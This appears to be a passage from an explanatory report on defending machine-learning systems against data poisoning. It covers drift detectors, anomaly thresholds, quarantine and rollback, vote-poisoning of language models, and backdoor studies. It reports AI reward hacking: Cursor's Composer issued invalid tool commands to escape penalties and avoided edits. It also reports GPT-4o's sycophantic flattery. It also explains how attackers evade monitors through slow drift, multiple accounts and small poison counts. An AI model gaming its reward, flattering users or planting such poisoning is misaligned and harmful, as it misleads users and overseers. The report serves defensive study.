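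The default threshold of 0.3 is also loose for numeric columns. Even if every poisoned value lies far outside the clean range, the divergence reaches 0.3 only when the attacker supplies about 49% of the data. A schema with minimum and maximum values would catch such values at once. But according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, the comparison function in Google's database service does not check the data against a schema. An operator who relies on it therefore needs a separate range check.

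An attacker can also avoid an alert by changing the data slowly. According to TensorFlow, the library's drift check compares consecutive batches, such as one day with the next. With a threshold of 0.01, an attacker could raise the share of cash by 0.9 percentage points a day without an alert. After ten days, the share would have risen from 42% to 51%, and the attacker would be supplying about 16% of the data. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline, an option described in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, would trigger an alert on the second day. But after a genuine change, a fixed baseline triggers an alert every day until someone updates it.

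Poisoning aimed at a small group can go unnoticed in the overall statistics, so the library can calculate separate statistics for each country, age group or other slice of the data. If poisoned examples make up 1% of a batch but all come from a country that accounts for 2% of the batch, they are half of that country's slice. However, more slices mean more comparisons and more false alarms.

### How a drift detector decides that a stream has changed

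An online learner can't always wait for a full day's data. Many streaming systems therefore use a drift detector that follows the model's errors, one prediction at a time. A common one, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), keeps the error rate p over all i predictions so far and estimates its random variation as

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

The detector stores the values of p and s that gave the lowest sum so far, p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min.

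Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, its lowest so far. Then s is about 0.95%, and the detector signals drift when p + s reaches 12.8%. If the model now starts to get 30% of its predictions wrong, p + s reaches that threshold after about 100 more predictions.

Two other detectors use the same information differently. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures how many predictions lie between one error and the next, and reacts when the gaps shrink. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

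A list of correct and incorrect predictions contains no information about why the errors increased. In the example, new software on the network could raise the error rate from 10% to 30%. If there are two classes, so could an attacker who flips 25% of the labels while the model remains as good as before:

0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30

Operators usually respond to drift by replacing part or all of the model with one trained on recent data. During a poisoning attack, this replaces a good model with one trained on poisoned examples. An attacker may also be able to shift the drift detector's reference values, as with the anomaly detectors in the previous section.

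The speed of a change in the data can help an engineer decide what to investigate first, but it shouldn't determine whether the model learns from the data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) says, as a rule of thumb, that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. But drift can also be abrupt. The document's own examples of possible causes include a switch from miles to kilometres and a merger, which can change a company's data access patterns almost overnight. A patient attacker can also make a change as gradual as they like.

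Accuracy alarms can also come too late. In a 2021 image-classification experiment by Pang and colleagues, accuracy stayed near normal and then fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, even though the gradients were clipped.

### False labels in device network traffic

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested poisoning, a defence and drift detectors together in *Online AutoML*. They used one public dataset of traffic from networks of connected devices and five streaming classifiers, all decision trees or combinations of trees. One attack changed the labels of randomly chosen training examples. The other added random noise to the inputs, up to 10% of each input's range, without changing the labels.

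Floors and caps on the inputs don't catch a changed label because the inputs stay the same. When a record of malicious traffic is marked as harmless, its packet sizes and timings don't change. The record also satisfies a schema, since "harmless" is a permitted label. The noise attack passes these checks too, because the researchers kept the altered values within each input's normal range.

Comparing label frequencies would catch a crude version of the attack. The results suggest that the test data had two classes, with about 94.2% of examples in the larger one. If the training data had the same mix, flipping 40% of all labels would reduce that share to about 59%, a distance of 0.35. But an attacker could flip 2% of the stream's labels in each direction, which would leave the overall frequencies unchanged while giving about a third of the examples in the smaller class the wrong label.

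The defence was a version of adversarial training. For each training batch, the researchers used the attack's method to create extra examples and trained the model on both the original batch and the extra examples. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the attack changed the labels.

| Classifier | Clean data, no defence | Clean data, with defence | 40% flipped, no defence | 40% flipped, with defence | All flipped, no defence | All flipped, with defence |
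|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2 | 5.8 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 70.3 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8 | 42.9 | 19.1 | 29.6 | 5.8 | 54.3 |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6 | 11.2 | 28.6 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 90.6 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2 | 12.3 | 83.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

On clean data, the defence ruined four of the five classifiers. With 40% of the labels flipped, it helped one classifier, leveraging bagging, and made the other four worse. Nwokoye and colleagues emphasise the best result under the strongest attack, 90.6% for streaming random patches, but the same defended classifier scored only 11.2% when every label was correct.

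The defence's design probably explains this. With only two classes, an extra example made by flipping a label has the opposite label from the one the model received, so it is wrong when the data is clean and right when the attacker has flipped every label. The defence therefore seems to rely on the incoming labels being false.

A model that always chose the larger class would match the 94.2% score reported without the defence, as well as the paper's other measures. The two Hoeffding trees and the adaptive random forest may therefore have learned almost nothing from the clean data. This would also explain why both Hoeffding trees kept their scores when 40% of the labels were false, since the larger class still had the most labels.

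The noise did less harm. With noise in 40% of examples, four of the five undefended classifiers scored between 89% and 98%. Only leveraging bagging fell sharply, to 60.7%, and the defence raised its score to 90.4%. On clean data, this version of the defence cut the Hoeffding tree's score from 94.2% to 68.6% and the adaptive tree's to 85.5%. It lowered the score of streaming random patches by about two points and slightly improved the scores of the other two classifiers.

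The drift detectors were little help in finding the poison. EDDM raised the most alarms, including 13 on clean data for the undefended Hoeffding tree. In the label experiments, none of its alarms coincided with a flipped label. In the noise experiment with the most alarms, only one of 24 coincided with an altered example, whereas about ten would have done so by chance because 40% of examples were altered. The method of matching alarms to examples may be at fault, since any alarm during training should coincide with a false label when every label in the training stream is false. Drift detectors also raise an alarm only after errors accumulate, so the alarm usually comes some time after the examples that caused it.

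The researchers used one dataset and left repeated runs and significance tests to future work. Small differences between the classifiers therefore mean little, but the damage the defence did on clean data is too large to dismiss as chance.

### How many alarms are real

Poisoned batches are probably rare in most systems, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of batches that are poisoned, d the share of those that the monitor detects and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

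πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service updates its model every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and attackers poison ten of those batches. A monitor that detects 90% of poisoned batches and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise nine real alarms and about 88 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the operator would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.1%.

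Checking many columns makes false alarms much more common. If the monitor checks 100 independent columns and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per batch, 63% of clean batches will set off at least one. That is about 5,500 batches a year, and engineers who receive that many alerts will soon stop reading them.

Requiring a second kind of evidence reduces false alarms. For example, the operator could block an update only if the data looks unusual and the updated model also does worse on a separate test. If the second test catches 90% of poisoned updates and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, there would be about eight real alarms and four false ones. But genuine drift can set off both tests, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

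False alarms also reduce accuracy if they stop the model from learning. *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, which describes a data-validation system at Meta, explains that blocking retraining too often leaves outdated models in service, while blocking it too rarely lets broken ones in. In a case study on Instagram data, the share of the system's alarms that were real was on average 2.1 times as high as with the baseline method. The same improvement in the hourly example would still leave four in five alarms false. Meta's system was designed to catch corruption caused by engineering bugs, whereas an attacker would try to avoid detection.

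### Delaying, testing and undoing updates

Alarms are often late or wrong, so an operator also needs ways to limit the damage before anyone knows what caused a change. One way is to quarantine new data by storing it for a time before the model learns from it. During that time users may report abuse, the true outcome may become known, or the operator may discover that an account is fake.

The NSA gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before the copy, too late for volunteers to correct them, and an industry analysis estimated that this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The NSA recommends holding back edits until someone has reviewed them, or copying pages in random order. Both force the attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer. However, an online learner then also learns about genuine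 changes late, so with a 24-hour quarantine, a model that updates every hour is always a day behind.

The operator can also test each update on trusted data and release it only if it passes. This would have prevented the release of the broken model in the 2021 experiment. Smaller drops in accuracy are harder to detect. If a model is right 94% of the time and the test has 1,000 examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, so a drop of one point could easily be due to chance.

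Running the old and new models on the same examples makes it easier to tell whether one is better, because the comparison then depends only on the examples that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the new model gets 30 examples wrong that the old one got right, and gets 10 right that the old one got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 500 tests.

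A targeted attack can still leave the overall score almost unchanged. If a trusted set of 10,000 files includes 50 from one family of malware, a model that misses the whole family loses only half a percentage point. The operator therefore needs enough examples of each important group and a separate score for each. The operator also needs to update the trusted set regularly as the data drifts.

A third measure is to limit how much data any one source can supply. If a batch has 10,000 examples and each account may contribute at most ten, an attacker needs 100 accounts to control 10% of the batch, rather than one. How well this protects the model depends on how much a new account or other source costs. Some public image collections, for example, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains and replace the pictures. According to the NSA, controlling enough pictures for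 an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection.

The NSA also suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to change many sites at once. But this rule excludes true information that only one site has published. F-Secure's tests showed that limits on a source's share of the total have a similar weakness with rare events.

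Finally, the operator needs old models and data to roll back to. Suppose a service saves a new model every hour, an attack begins at 9:00 on Monday and an engineer confirms it at 17:00 on Wednesday. By then 56 versions are suspect. If the service keeps only the last 24, it has no clean model to return to. The saved models and data therefore have to go back further than the longest time an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

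Returning to Monday's model also loses more than two days of learning from clean examples. To recover it, the operator has to train the old model on those examples, which is possible only if the system has stored them along with their sources. The NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of data changes, and advises operators to stop training and audit the database if the database's certificate fails a check. Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* describes saving the data's statistics at regular intervals. These can help establish when an attack began, but a model can't learn from them.

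### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers data poisoning, but applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Their technical protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe input limits, filters or alarm thresholds, or specify whether a registered user who sends false feedback counts as an unauthorised third party.

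Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such feedback loops can change the distribution of the data. For example, a bank's model may refuse loans to a certain group, so the bank never learns which of those applicants would have repaid. This can happen without an attacker, and a poisoning filter wouldn't help because every example is genuine.

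These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The NSA document is voluntary guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed to it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May 2025 and encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

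The guidance is more specific than Article 15. It recommends a new check whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and anomaly detection before training. It also recommends that operators filter and normalise data before any process that changes the model's weights. A company that retrains once a month can do this in a scheduled review. An online learner's weights change with every update, so following the same advice requires an automatic check on each new example or batch. The guidance gives no acceptable false positive rate for these checks and no minimum period for keeping old models.

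## Language models that learn from user feedback

Some companies train their chatbots and coding assistants on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted line of code or a complaint in the next message. Because outsiders supply this data, they can poison it. The data consists of text and votes instead of measurements, which changes what an operator can limit.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

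The code editor Cursor has a built-in AI model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains this model by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each one.

In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

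0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R the reward. The basic update changes the weights by

η R ∇ log π(a|s)

Training on user feedback makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about the same number of suggestions.

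The method works properly only with users' reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, updates the weights and releases the next one. In September 2025 a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Users can take part in this kind of training without rating anything. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A distracted programmer therefore sends the same signal as one who dislikes the suggestion.

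### Continuous updating and periodic retraining

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions into rewards. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant decline. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

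These batches are much larger than those of the online learners in earlier sections, but the short cycle matters more to an attacker because it lets them see the effect of their feedback within hours and adjust it. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses malicious users or a limit on one account's influence.

Other companies retrain less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a series of custom models for its Copilot assistant, which the company improves in response to developer feedback. Jain writes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. Cursor also publishes named releases, such as Composer 2.5, alongside its frequent updates.

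A company that retrains its model periodically has weeks to inspect user votes before training on them. Poisoned votes can still do harm, because an attacker can accumulate them before the next training run.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an early case of poisoning by users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and otherwise abusive messages. Some of the worst were text that users had told Tay to repeat. The incident is good evidence that hostile users will turn up quickly. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how Tay learned, or whether its weights changed during those hours, so the incident is weak evidence about online learning.

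### Changing a model for everyone by voting

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user can change a model for all its users. Their attacker can write prompts and vote on the responses, but can't write the responses or access the training system. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes the responses that contain it.

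The researchers simulated the votes and mixed them with a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, a method for training on single upvotes and downvotes. Most tests used 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. After training, the model answered questions that included none of the attacker's prompts.

| False content | Multiple choice before the attack | Multiple choice after | Open-ended answers after |
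|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | no effect |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% | no effect |
| Insecure code | not given | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only such scores would have noticed nothing.

The researchers also varied the amount of clean feedback in the fake news experiment. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. The number of poisoned votes mattered much more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while most clean votes concern other matters and so don't counteract them.

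A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a false answer to one question with probability p = 5% and the true answer otherwise. An upvote is a reward of 1, a downvote is a reward of −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The model stores the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). By the policy-gradient rule, an upvote for the false answer raises z by

0.1 × (1 − p)

or 0.095. An honest user upvotes the true answer and downvotes the false one, which on average lowers z by

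0.1 × 2p(1 − p)

or 0.0095. The attacker's vote therefore counts ten times as much as an honest one, because it rewards an answer that the model rarely gives. If nobody else votes on this question, 39 upvotes raise the probability of the false answer to 50%. Ten thousand honest votes on other questions would leave it unchanged. In a real model all questions share the same weights, so those votes would have some effect, but perhaps not much.

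The attack was much weaker in open-ended answers, which are closer to normal use. The false facts did not appear in these answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 votes, but they appeared in 16% of them when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely.

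The results also depend on the training method. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of responses, the researchers report 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these figures comparable to KTO's, but both are far below 51% to 65%. It is also unclear from their wording whether 11% is the rate or the increase. They checked their results on only one other model, also with 7 billion weights, and did not test any defences. Commercial services may have safeguards that would stop the attack.

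### Capping the reward, the update and the user

The reward for one response usually has a floor and a cap. In Jain's example, no reaction can count for more than 0.75 or less than −0.25, so an attacker can't send an extreme value like the x = 100 that wrecked the one-weight model. But an attacker can still choose which permitted value to send. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, and automated accounts always reject it. Once these accounts supply more than a sixth of the reactions, the overall acceptance rate falls below 25% and the model learns to stop showing that kind of suggestion.

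The operator can also limit the size of an update by clipping gradients or by penalising the model for moving far from its earlier version. KTO has a built-in limit of this kind. It passes each vote through an S-shaped curve, so a vote has little further effect once the model has moved far in that vote's direction. The attacks by Hillel and colleagues worked despite this limit because each poisoned vote needed to move the model only slightly.

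Capping votes per user fails against someone with many accounts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 honest votes a day from 20,000 users, of whom 18,000 vote twice and 2,000 vote 32 times. The table shows how many accounts an attacker needs to cast 100 votes, the number that changed the model's answers about financial news, and how many they need to supply a tenth of all counted votes.

| Daily cap per user | Honest votes lost | Accounts needed for 100 votes | Accounts needed for a tenth of the votes |
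|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 112 |
| 10 | 44% | 10 | 623 |
| 1 | 80% | 100 | 2,223 |

The cap protects fairly well against an attack that needs a large share of the votes. If the attack needs only a fixed number of votes, the attacker needs just 100 accounts even under the strictest cap, which also discards four fifths of the service's honest feedback. An attacker with one account could instead cast one vote a day for 100 days, unless the cap covers a longer period.

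Giving every user the same total weight would keep more information from the heavy users than discarding votes. But the attacker's accounts could easily outnumber the honest ones on a subject that few people ask about, as with F-Secure's rare program launches.

A hundred free accounts may cost an attacker almost nothing, while a hundred subscriptions at $20 each cost $2,000 a month. A service could count votes only from paying customers or from accounts with a long history, but it would then learn nothing from new users, whose needs may differ. It could also look for a sudden cluster of votes on one subject, although real news produces such clusters too.

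### When the votes are genuine

User feedback can make a model worse even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so their votes probably made the problem worse.

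Suppose a frank response gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' votes, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the votes make up 20% of the total reward, the frank response scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when the weight of the votes passes one third. An operator can also cap this weight. Unlike a cap per user, this limits the combined influence of all voters, however many accounts they have, but the model also learns less from correct feedback.

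Filtering votes or capping each user's influence would not have helped, because the votes were ordinary and came from a very large number of people. OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update either. The automatic tests gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was not an independent check, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

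The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be harder for an attacker to fake than a click, but it also takes longer to measure.

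Cursor at first filtered out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping such examples and counting them as failures. In another case, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

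When a language model learns from user feedback, its own behaviour produces the data, whereas the filters in earlier sections only removed data that others had supplied. The rule for discarding examples therefore becomes part of what the model learns from.

### Why text has no floor or cap

Unlike votes, which have a limited range, the text they refer to has no range to clip. A language model converts text into tokens and numbers each one by its place in a list. Token 40,000 isn't larger than token 5 in any useful sense, and clipping it to 30,000 would replace it with an unrelated word.

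An operator can set limits on measurable properties of a text, such as its length or the probability a language model assigns it. These limits catch gibberish, along with some genuine text such as tables or rare languages, but they miss false sentences made of ordinary words. For example, "take 20 mg twice a day" and "take 200 mg twice a day" are both common instructions, and which one is dangerous depends on the drug. In the insecure code that Hillel and colleagues tested, the harmful part was an ordinary setting that turns off the check on a server's identity. Programmers sometimes use this setting legitimately on their own test machines.

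A filter has to judge such an example by what the text means. Some companies already use language models as filters. GitHub used them to remove ambiguous or uninformative samples when training a model that suggests edits. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-4o to recognise poisoned answers, and it agreed with human reviewers in every case they checked. But the researchers had given the model a list of the false claims to look for, which an operator under attack would not have.

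### The 250-document study

The defences in earlier sections often rest on the assumption that an attacker needs a certain share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports results that contradict this for one kind of attack. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Pretraining is not online learning, but the result matters for any system that takes in text from strangers.

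Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

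Fine-tuning is the later stage in which developers teach a trained model how to behave. There too, as in the voting experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

A defence that detects poisoning only above a minimum share of the data would miss attacks this small. The batch comparison in the previous section, with its threshold of 0.01, can't detect a poisoned share below 1%, and the share in the largest model was about 6,000 times smaller than that. Measuring average accuracy doesn't help either, because the trigger phrase almost never occurs in a normal test.

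A filter that examines each document can still help by reducing the number that get through. If it removes 60% of the poisoned documents, 250 become 100, which was too few. An attacker who knows this can send more. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches a share d of them, the attacker needs

250/(1 − d)

documents, or 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. In a collection of 260 million documents, though, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would remove 260,000 clean ones.

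Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been introduced. They also found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor behaviour. If so, a service that updates its model several times a day gives a patient attacker more updates to exploit.

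The number 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic stresses that the study tested a narrow, low-stakes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally do before release.

*SilentCall* (2026) found that planting a backdoor took several times more poisoned examples than earlier work had reported. It fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, trying to plant a backdoor in the way the model uses tools. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data gave no protection, so the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in earlier work.

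Studies disagree about how a model's size affects whether poison survives later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name or product over another. After instruction fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

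Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a backdoor that makes a coding agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data only. With the more successful of their two triggers, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when only 0.0005% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

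One study planted a general preference and the other a backdoor, which may explain why their results disagree. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training has many chances to correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and clean training data may never contain the trigger. The most effective poison used by Hu and colleagues was a set of ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes that stated a false rule in plain prose, so a filter for gibberish would have let them through.
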